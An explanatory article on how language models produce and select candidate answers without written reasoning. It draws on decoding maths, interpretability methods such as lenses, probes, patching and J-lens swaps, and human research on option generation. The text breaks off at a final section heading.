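# How language models generate candidate answers and plans without explicit deliberation

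## How a language model turns a text into its next word

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. The user's message is the text so far, and the model continues it with a reply, which it produces one small piece at a time. Sometimes the model compares several options in writing before choosing one, but often it gives an answer without any written reasoning.

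In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. It answered "Soccer", though tennis or rugby would have been equally valid. Did the network also represent other sports before it produced the word, and if so, did some process select soccer over them?

A *candidate*, or option, is a possible answer, word, plan or action that the network represents, or that a system produces, before one is selected. *Generation* is the process that makes candidates available, and *selection* settles on one of them. *Explicit deliberation* means weighing options in written text that the model produces before its answer. The model answered "Soccer" without explicit deliberation. Whether it still generated candidates and selected one depends on what happened between the request and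 the word.

### From text to scores

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The running list at each position is called the *residual stream*, and each layer reads from it and adds to its numbers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer holds at one position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

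A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. Its second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what already stands at the position, and often retrieves facts as well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

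activation after layer *n* = the token's starting numbers + everything that layers 1 to *n* have added

Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can persist into later ones, and one activation can carry many pieces of information at once. The architecture therefore makes it possible to represent several sports at the same time, but that does not mean the network does so.

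Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The model predicts the next word from that position. After the final layer, a fixed matrix (the *unembedding* matrix) converts the activation there into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. One complete run from the input text to the logits is a *forward pass*, which does not itself select a word.

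### From scores to a word

The *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47, so the first token's probability is 20.09 / 28.47, or 70.5%. The other two tokens get 26.0% and 3.5%.

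*Temperature* is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax:

probability of token *v* = exp(score of *v* / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

At a temperature of 0.5 the three logits become 6, 4 and 0, and the probabilities sharpen. At 2 they flatten.

| Temperature | Token with logit 3 | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
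| 1 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With a gap of 1, the leading token is 2.7 times as probable as the second. Halving the temperature doubles the gap and raises that ratio to 7.4, but doesn't change the order of the tokens.

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest score. *Sampling* draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after removing the less likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. In the toy example at temperature 1, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, which total 96.5%, and drops the third. Rescaling the remaining probabilities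 to total 100% gives 73.1% and 26.9%.

Ji and colleagues describe decoding as a layer on top of the model's scores, which gives a first, limited answer to the question about soccer. The choice is always made by a short piece of code outside the network, which works on numbers and has no access to what the words mean. How much is left for this code to decide varies widely. *What Could the Model Have Said?*, a USC classroom exercise with a small live model, has students compare the prompt "The capital of France is", where one word dominates, with "The most important thing about education is", where several words have similar probabilities. If "Soccer" has 99% of the probability, the network's scores have in effect determined the word before the draw, whereas at 30% the result depends mostly on chance.

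### One token after another

The network adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the probability of a whole answer as the product of each token's probability given the text before it. For example, the probability of "ice hockey" is the probability of "ice" times the probability of "hockey" given "ice". An early choice can change everything after it. In the second half of the USC exercise, students generate a sentence from "A university should", replace an early word with one of its alternatives, and let the model continue from there. The rest of the new sentence often differs from the original.

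This procedure shows that a coherent sentence does not require a plan for the whole of it. USC concludes that the coherence of a generated sentence is an effect of this chaining and not evidence of a plan. The first part of that conclusion is too strong, because the network might still represent a later word before generating it, and nobody can determine whether it does by looking at one distribution after another.

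The same loop explains why written reasoning can make a difference. In *chain of thought*, the model writes reasoning text before its final answer, and every token of that text becomes input for the passes that follow. If the reasoning contains "rugby, or perhaps soccer", each later pass can use both words. The work within one forward pass leaves no such text. Later positions can still use the activations at earlier positions through attention, but the network would compute the same activations again from the same text, so a draw adds only the token itself.

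A language model can do quite elaborate work that doesn't appear in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on working out 3² − 2. The model's output was the sentence, but midway through the word "crookedly", the researchers' readouts of its internal activity showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

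### Why a ranked list of words is not yet a set of options

Printing the ten most probable next tokens doesn't settle the soccer question. Tennis and basketball may be on the list, but for several reasons, that doesn't show that the model considered them.

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, including tokens that make no sense as a sport. Whoever prints the list chooses whether to stop at ten or twenty. Tokens also don't match answers one to one. Some models write numbers digit by digit, so the token "2" may be the answer 2 or the start of 20. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) therefore multiplies the probabilities of the two digits for a two-digit answer, and counts "2" as an answer only if the next token ends the text. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses language models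 to simulate survey answers, takes the 20 most probable first tokens for each question and keeps only those that are valid option letters. Several tokens can also give the same answer, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", which are separate entries in the list.

A high rank also doesn't mean that the network has evaluated an option's quality. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on the opening token of an answer. Gemma4-31B-it puts 99.5% of its probability on a single opener, and Qwen3.6-27B puts 97.4%. The researchers forced answers to begin with each of the 20 highest-ranked openers and measured how often the answers were correct. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the first opener was between about a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, yet the difference in correctness never exceeded 6.3 percentage points. A model can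 therefore overwhelmingly favor one token even when the choice makes almost no difference to correctness. The gap could well be larger for a token that states the answer itself, since an opener may commit the answer to very little.

The deeper problem is that the list shows only the network's final output. A network could arrive at the same probabilities by representing five sports and comparing them, or by going straight from the request to the probabilities without representing any sport as an alternative. Telling which happened requires examining the activations.

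### Reading the network and changing it

Researchers have four main methods for studying a model's activations. Two read information out of an activation, and the other two change the activation to test whether the output changes.

A *lens* translates an activation from the middle of the network into words. The simplest version, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate layer. It works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the network represents information in a different format. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Because of this, on prompts that involve an unstated intermediate step, it tends to show the final output instead of that step. A newer variant, the J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely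 to produce, immediately or later, averaged over many contexts.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover one piece of information from activations. To find out whether a layer's activations indicate whether a text is French, the researcher collects them from French and English sentences, trains the classifier on them, and tests it on activations from new sentences. Unlike a lens, which produces words from the model's own vocabulary, a probe detects only the information that the researcher chose in advance.

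*Activation patching* takes three forward passes, in the account that Kulumba and colleagues give. The first is a clean run on the input of interest, in which the researcher stores the activations. The second is a corrupted run, with part of the input destroyed so that the output changes. The third repeats the corrupted run but puts one stored activation back in its place. If the original output returns, that activation carried something that mattered. The usual measure is the difference in logits between two competing outputs:

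recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) × 100%

Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 points in the clean run and trails it by 2 in the corrupted run. A patch that puts "Paris" ahead by 1 has recovered 3 of the 6 points lost, or 50%.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to an activation during the forward pass, which then continues. A common method takes the average activation over cases that show a behaviour, subtracts the average over cases that don't, and adds some multiple of the difference to the activation. Researchers have used steering to push models towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that success with one direction does not show that it is the network's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

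Researchers use patching and steering because reading information out of a model does not show that the model uses it, and a model can hold a lot of information it doesn't use. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed a picture to models that take both images and text, and asked whether it contained a certain object. For one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the residual stream recovered the object's colour 85% of the time, against 12% by chance, and a few dozen of the final logits were enough to recover it 84% of the time. Probes could also recover properties the question had never mentioned, such as size or material. Once the yes or no was fixed, the model needed none of this information to reply.

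In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a probe uses to detect truth also affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements True or False but to answer wrongly, and split its activations into thousands of component features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half the data and measured the effect on the other half, the difference narrowed to 12.2% for features high on both lists against 8.5% for those only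 the probe relied on. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size, and the result comes from one probe in one model.

Models can also use information that probes detect poorly or not at all. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some activations in the middle layers of image models affect the model's count of objects, although a probe can barely read the count from them. Kulumba and colleagues found a signal in a language model that determined the output even though their probes could not detect it for many layers. A probe's failure to detect a candidate is therefore weak evidence that the candidate was absent.

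In the sport example, the researchers applied the J-lens at the colon just before the answer, and it listed "Soccer" near the top in a late layer. They then replaced the part of the activation along the soccer direction with an equal amount along the rugby direction, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". The model's answer therefore depended on its representation of soccer. The experiment doesn't show that rugby was a candidate before the swap, since the researchers introduced it themselves, choosing replacements from outside the model's ten most likely outputs.

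## What separates proposing options from choosing between them

Someone deciding what to cook for dinner could make any of thousands of dishes, but usually only a few come to mind. Psychologists call these the *consideration set*. Researchers have often studied decisions by giving people two options and observing how they choose, which leaves out the earlier step of generating the options.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues proposed in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021) that the two steps rely on different estimates of how good an option is. A *cached value* is a stored average of past experience, such as "steak is good". A *context-specific value* is one the person works out on the spot, such as "steak is a bad choice tonight because the guest is vegetarian". On this account, cached values bring a few candidates to mind, and the person then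 uses planning to compare only those. The evidence comes from nine experiments with 3,972 people, not counting the almost one third of recruits whom the researchers excluded.

A simulation in the same paper shows why this split could be efficient. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, working out one context-specific value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates everything picks the best action but can act only once. One that always takes the action with the highest cached value can act 41 times, but often badly. If it first evaluates the five actions with the highest cached values, each choice and action takes 30 units in total, so it can act about 34 times. The agents earned the most by considering between 2 and 12 actions when cached values were an imperfect guide to the current situation. This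 advantage disappears if cached values are a perfect guide, or if they are fairly reliable and acting takes very little time, because the agent then does better by acting more often without evaluating.

### The months experiment

People's cached values usually agree with what suits the situation, so an experiment has to pull the two apart. One design does this with the months of the year:

1. The researchers give each month a value from 1 to 12 points, at random for each participant.
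2. In each of 132 trials, the participant chooses between two months, earns the points for the chosen one and sees the values of both.
3. The participant then gets an unrelated task, which is to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The pay runs from 1 cent for A to 26 cents for Z, and the time limit is 25 seconds.
4. Afterwards the researchers show all twelve months, one at a time, and ask whether each had come to mind.

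The best answer is May, which earns 25 cents regardless of how many points it had before. If cached values guide only generation, people should think of months with many points more often, but be no more likely to choose them once they have thought of them.

The results fit this prediction, although the effect on generation is small. In the first study, with 324 people, the fitted model implies that the odds of coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a 12-point month as for a 1-point month. Two further studies gave ratios of about 1.3 and 1.4. Among the months that came to mind, the old points had no detectable effect on which one people chose, but each step up in rank by third letter multiplied a month's odds of being chosen by about ten.

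People also thought of the very worst months somewhat more often than middling ones, so extreme values may stand out. In another study, the researchers found no significant effect of value among participants who learned months that lost them points instead of earning them. Perhaps only gains leave the kind of stored value that guides which options people think of, or perhaps the tendencies to think of good options and of extreme ones cancelled out. These findings also rely on people's memory of which months they had thought of.

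### What it takes to call them separate

A model could propose options first and choose between them afterward, and both steps could still be parts of a single process. To call them separate, researchers would have to show that each can change without the other, that they use different information, and that one can fail while the other works.

The random points changed which months came to mind but not how people chose among them. Morris and colleagues also reversed what counts as a good choice, by telling half of a group of 387 people to name the dinner they would most want and the other half the dinner they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner thought of liked foods over six times as often as people looking for a good dinner thought of disliked ones. If generation had simply reversed along with the goal, the first rate would have been no higher than the second. People might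 know more foods they like than foods they dislike, which would produce the same pattern. A version with months rules this out, but the researchers call its results preliminary because only one of its two rounds of data reached significance.

The evidence shows that proposing and choosing differ by degree in the information they use. In another of the experiments, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, chewy or full of seeds. Of the foods that came to mind, they rated 66% as better than average in general and 49% as better than average for the situation. Of the foods they chose, 85% were better than average for the situation. General liking had no significant effect on the choice, but suitability had a small effect on what came to mind. People can probably search their memory for something dry or crisp, so they use some knowledge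 of the situation before they start choosing.

The months task shows how generating options and choosing between them can fail separately. Suppose someone thinks of April, June and October, and answers October. They chose correctly among those three, because October's third letter, T, comes later in the alphabet than R or N, but they missed the best answer because May never came to mind. Someone who thinks of May and October but answers October has chosen badly. Both people give the same answer and earn the same 20 cents. There is also some evidence from a 2017 study by Peters, Fellows and Sheldon, cited by Morris and colleagues, in which patients with damage to a brain region that matters for storing values had trouble generating options. This meets only half of the criterion, and a stronger case would add patients who generate good options but choose badly among them.

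Even if the two processes meet all of these criteria, they don't have to run in strict order. People probably think of a few options, evaluate them, and think of more if none is good enough.

### A chess expert and a habit

Suppose a chess expert looks at a position, thinks of one move, and plays it, and it is the best move on the board. Her training has made her so good at generating moves that selection seems unnecessary. But she may have checked the move before playing it, which counts as selection because she could have rejected it. Her success alone doesn't show whether she did. To find out, a researcher could alter the position slightly so that the same move still looks natural but now loses. If she thinks of the move and rejects it, she has an evaluation step that works separately from the step that proposed it. If she plays it anyway, the experiment has found no sign of a separate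 evaluation step, at least at that speed.

A driver who means to go to the shops on a Saturday might turn towards the office instead. Only one option came to mind, and the driver didn't compare it with the purpose of the trip. Morris and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of their model. With a single candidate, context-specific values play no part, and the model behaves exactly like habit. The criteria for separating proposing from choosing fail here, because nobody can change the choice without changing what came to mind, and a selection error requires more than one option. Calling the turn "generation without selection" or "selection of the only option" makes no difference to any prediction.

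Proposing and choosing can therefore be separate in one decision and not in the next, even in the same person. The same may be true of a language model. When it answers "Soccer", it could be proposing and choosing in one step, like the driver, or checking a proposed answer first, like the expert who checks her move.

### The order in which options appear

If people generate options by value, the good ones should come early. In the three experiments in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, people's first options tended to be good and similar in meaning, while later options were worse and less alike.

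Value does not explain why one option follows another. Dracheva and Phillips (2025), in *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space*, gave 134 people three minutes per problem to list possible actions. For a problem in which a man's car breaks down on the way to a flight, one participant's list included calling an Uber, having the highway patrol tow the car, calling the airport, hitchhiking and walking. Dracheva and Phillips compared listing options to the way an animal looks for food that grows in patches, searching one patch for a while and then moving to another. This should produce many short pauses between options and a few very long ones, and the participants' thinking times did follow that pattern. The evidence is weaker for the more exact claim that the pauses follow the mathematical law associated with efficient foraging, because a different long-tailed distribution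 fitted the times better in five of the six problems.

*Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* compared lists of options written by people with lists from two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 often went back to groups of similar options it had already left, while people moved on more steadily. GPT-4 went back less often than people and spent less time in each group. The two models, both now old, differ from people in opposite directions, so it is hard to generalize about how language models list options.

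Models also leave out different options than people do. Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025), in *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, gave three small models 106 posts from an advice forum on Reddit and compared the models' suggestions with those in users' replies. The models proposed distinct alternatives, including some that no user had mentioned, but they often missed suggestions that people had made, so a long and varied list can still lack an important option.

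### Samples that drift towards an ideal

Morris and colleagues found that an option's general goodness affects whether it comes to mind, even when that goodness is irrelevant. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They propose that a model's sample has a *descriptive* component, which reflects what is statistically typical, and a *prescriptive* component, which reflects what is ideal.

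To test this without interference from what a model already knows, the researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed a grade for each of 100 people and the hours they spent on the hobby, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. More hours earned better grades in one condition and worse grades in another. In a control condition, people near the mean got the best grades. The researchers told GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours and, in separate runs, to report the average. They repeated each condition 100 times.

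| Which hours get the best grades | Mean of the reported averages | Mean of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly every time, so the shift does not come from misjudging the data. The shift disappeared when the researchers assigned grades at random or removed them. A simple pull towards the ideal does not explain why the samples moved 8.5 hours towards a low ideal but only 1.8 hours towards a high one.

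For real concepts, such as hours of television a day, nobody controls what the model has learned. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore asked each model for an average, an ideal and a sample, and measured how far the sample had moved:

shift = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so a positive shift always means movement towards the ideal. Dividing the shift by the distance between average and ideal makes concepts comparable. If a model gave 4 hours as the average, 2 as the ideal and 3 as its sample, the shift would be 1 hour, or half the distance. Across 500 concepts and 15 models, samples fell on the ideal side of the average more often than chance would explain. When GPT-4 played a doctor, it tended to assign patients recovery times shorter than its own average. A later summary of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*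 (2025), reports that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in models with more training to follow instructions.

The resemblance to people is real but limited. In the months experiment, participants reported what had come to mind as well as what they chose, so the researchers could tell that the old points affected which options came to mind. GPT-4 produced only its final number, so the ideal may have affected either which numbers became available or the choice among them. Another, more ordinary explanation for the glubbing result is that a prompt full of grades makes "pick a sample" look like a request for a good one. The effect persisted when Sivaprasad and colleagues tried other wordings, including explicit instructions to avoid the bias, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

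### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o 200 times to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they forbade 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

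The researchers also gave the model exact targets, such as A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. They measured the error as *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed ones. For the 70% A target, GPT-4o answered A every time, so its error was (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30. When the target was 30% A and 70% B, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answer. Over five targets, the average error stayed between 0.43 and 0.52 for every version of the prompt that asked for one draw per call, including versions with step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt told the model to describe the distribution in a single call, the error fell to 0.03.

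Raising the temperature cannot fix this. For some targets, the leading answer's logit was more than 14 points above the runner-up's. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. Temperature divides the gap, so the temperature would have to be about 14 / 0.85, or nearly 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Much of the problem arises during *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. OLMo-2's error rose with each stage of instruction tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on code, without instructions, did not increase Qwen's error. The base models were hardly reliable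 either, and all three failed on both of the more complex targets. The researchers had no matching base versions of the larger models to compare.

This finding changes how to read the glubbing control, which shows that GPT-4's samples had the right centre but much less about whether they had the right spread. When the best grades were near the mean, the samples did not differ significantly from the input data, and Sivaprasad and colleagues concluded that statistics alone drove the sampling. But their test mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another, so a hundred answers of exactly 45 could pass it.

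The prompts stated the target distributions, so a model could describe them by repeating the numbers. Survey questions are a better test of the difference between describing a distribution and drawing from it, because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. Their usual method was to have GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, income and party, and to pool the answers. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real survey, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked directly for the distribution. When the same question was put to the same invented person 50 times, the answer never changed for 57% of the person-question pairs. The model therefore had information about the other answers, but it rarely affected the answer the model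 gave.

### Fixation and the diversity of ideas

Requests for ideas have no correct distribution, and the lack of variety in the answers takes a different form. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) distinguish two causes in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. The first is that separate sessions with one model all draw on the same pooled knowledge, whereas a birdwatcher and a software engineer know different things and so start from different places when they think about fitness products. The second is what psychologists call *fixation*, in which early ideas constrain later ones within a session. Someone who begins with a device that tracks progress may then think of more tracking devices. A model can get stuck in a similar way because it predicts each new idea from text that includes its earlier ones.

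Deng and colleagues had each person, and each session with GPT-4o, propose ten fitness products one at a time with the earlier ideas in view. Giving each session the persona of an ordinary individual made the sessions differ more from each other, but it worsened fixation within a session because the persona stays in the text throughout. Fixation decreased when the model first wrote short titles, then revised them to be more different, and only then wrote out the full ideas. Together the two methods produced more diverse ideas than people did. The researchers replicated the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the weakness is not limited to older models.

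The second method, explicit deliberation, affects both which options the model generates and which one it chooses. When a model writes out a comparison of options, it may not have finished generating them.

Deng and colleagues also criticize a common way of measuring diversity, in which software turns each idea into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit got a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed. A model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope got 0.71 because both descriptions mention sensors and an app. The comparisons of option sequences in people, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also rely on semantic similarity, so part of the reported difference may lie in how people and models phrase their options.

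### What outputs cannot settle

When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4o answers heads 85% of the time, and this bias could come from either generation or selection. The network may represent both heads and tails and then choose heads far too often, which would be a fault in selection, or the instruction to flip a coin may make only heads available, which would be a fault in generation. GPT-4o can describe a fair coin, but this doesn't show which process is at fault, because a request for a description is a different input and may bring up outcomes that a request for a flip does not.

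Lists have the same limitation. When a model lists ten sports, each one it writes can prompt the next, so the list doesn't show that the model represents several sports when it has to name only one. Researchers also cannot simply copy Morris and colleagues and ask afterwards what came to mind. People remember their own thinking imperfectly, but in a pilot study they reported more options when they had been given more time, as one would expect if the reports at least partly reflect what came to mind. A model's reply to such a question is newly generated text, and nobody can check it without an independent measure of what the network represented.

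Behavioural experiments can still narrow the possibilities. A researcher could change the value of an option, as in the months experiment, and see whether the model's answer changes with it. If it does, the answer depends on that value, but the change may have affected generation, selection, or a single step that does both. Telling these apart requires reading and changing the model's activations.

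## Several candidate answers inside one forward pass

Tennis could be present in the model's activations in two ways before it answers "Soccer". The network may represent tennis only because a question about sport brings related words with it, or tennis may be an answer the model is close to giving. Only in the second case is tennis a candidate. For a word to count as one, three things should be true:

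1. Researchers can read the word from the activations before the model answers.
2. The activations represent it as a possible answer, and not only as something associated with the topic.
3. Strengthening or weakening that representation makes the model more or less likely to give that answer.

A word can meet some of these conditions and fail others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026), which reported the soccer experiment, describes two other experiments that show how. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages that never named the language they were written in, including one in Spanish. The researchers could read the language's name from the activations about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the passage. When they replaced Spanish with French in the activations,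 the model named French as the language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the word had no visible effect on the continuation.

In the second experiment, the model read 63 sentences that hinted at something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. When the researchers removed the representation of France from some of the middle layers, the model wrongly gave the hinted answer about five times as often. The representation had been helping the model avoid saying "France", so a word that affects the answer may not be a candidate for it.

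### How the J-lens works

Suppose a researcher changes one number in a middle-layer activation by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If raising the number by 0.01 raises one of the final numbers by 0.03, the ratio is 3. A table of all such ratios, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a final number, is called a *Jacobian* matrix. The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, uses an average of many such tables:

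1. The researchers run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and compute the ratios between a layer ℓ and the end of the network.
2. They average the ratios over every starting position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and every passage. The result is one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

3. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ. This estimates how the activation would typically affect the end of the network.
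4. They rescale the result, apply the model's own unembedding matrix W and the softmax, and sort the tokens by score:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h))

The averaging in step 2 separates a representation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. In the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a representation of a spider makes the model more likely to say "8". Averaged over a thousand unrelated passages, that effect should mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider".

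The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so it ignores any changes the remaining layers make. For one question with a hidden intermediate step, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also listed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in about the first 58% of the network it listed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Through most of the network, the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a method that anticipates the output tends to miss the steps leading to it. On questions with a hidden step, removing a J-lens direction disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

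In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens's readouts are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they show topics, intermediate results and possible answers. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token.

At each layer, the method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a *J-lens vector*. Because there are more tokens than numbers in an activation, a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation, so finding one would be uninformative. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and only positive amounts of each. The *J-space* is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. Software approximates a real activation with one of these mixtures, which is called the activation's J-space part. The remainder is the non-J-space part. The J-space part never accounted for more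 than 10% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers can also use the J-lens vectors to exchange one word for another. They put the vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix V and work out how much of each the activation contains. These two amounts are its coordinates, c. Then they swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + V(swapped c − c)

For example, if an activation contains 5 units of soccer and 1 unit of rugby, the swap subtracts 4 units of soccer and adds 4 of rugby.

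### Naming an item from fourteen categories

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, presents the swap from soccer to rugby as evidence that the J-space influences the model's answer rather than just tracking it. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap with fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals. They swapped the model's choice for a random item from the same category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

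They then tested whether any other representation of the item would work as well. To get one without the J-lens, they gave the model prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaling every change to the same size.

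| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variation | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| The J-space part of the two concepts | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new item back into the J-space, the remainder had no effect. Most of what the network represents about soccer therefore has little to do with whether it says "soccer" when asked to name a sport. The 88% is the share of trials in which the new item became one of the five most likely answers, so the model would not necessarily have named it that often.

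As with rugby, the swaps don't show that the model was already considering the new item. To look for alternatives that were already present, the researchers took ten possible answers in each category and compared their order in the J-lens at three layers with their order in the model's final scores. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was typically high and increased towards the later layers, so the model's activations already contained information about which alternatives were more likely before it named an item.

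Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers construct the lens from the effects that activations have on outputs. J-lens vectors also overlap, so a strong representation of soccer could raise the scores of tennis and rugby in the readout even if the network represented neither separately. The correlation is good evidence that the activations contain a ranking, but weaker evidence that they contain ten separate options.

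### How much fits at once

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active together by rebuilding each activation from these vectors, adding one vector at a time. They stopped when another vector improved the match no more than a random direction would, typically at about 25 vectors.

That may amount to fewer than 25 concepts, since several vectors can represent one idea. The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any of the layers where the lens works well. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at any one time. This number did not grow as the list went on, because earlier words dropped out. Only one or two words were present at a single layer, so the total of six comes from different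 layers representing different words.

The results were very different when all the words belonged to one category. After the single word "shark", the J-lens listed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a list, nearly all 80 related words were present, including words the model had not yet read. When a list changed from animals to colours, colour words filled most of the readout after just one colour. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, individual words stayed present throughout their block and disappeared within a few words of the next one, because the category had changed and not because of the number of words that had gone by.

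How much fits in one forward pass also depends on the task. The researchers had the model copy a sentence while thinking about two things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both could appear at the same token. If one was present, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. When the model had to think about a concept and solve an arithmetic problem, the corresponding figures were 9% and 29%, so the two mostly appeared at different tokens. The arithmetic answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when the model had only the problem to solve, and in 72% when it also had to think about a concept. A network may therefore have more trouble representing one idea while computing another than representing two ideas at once.

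### A set of options or one general idea

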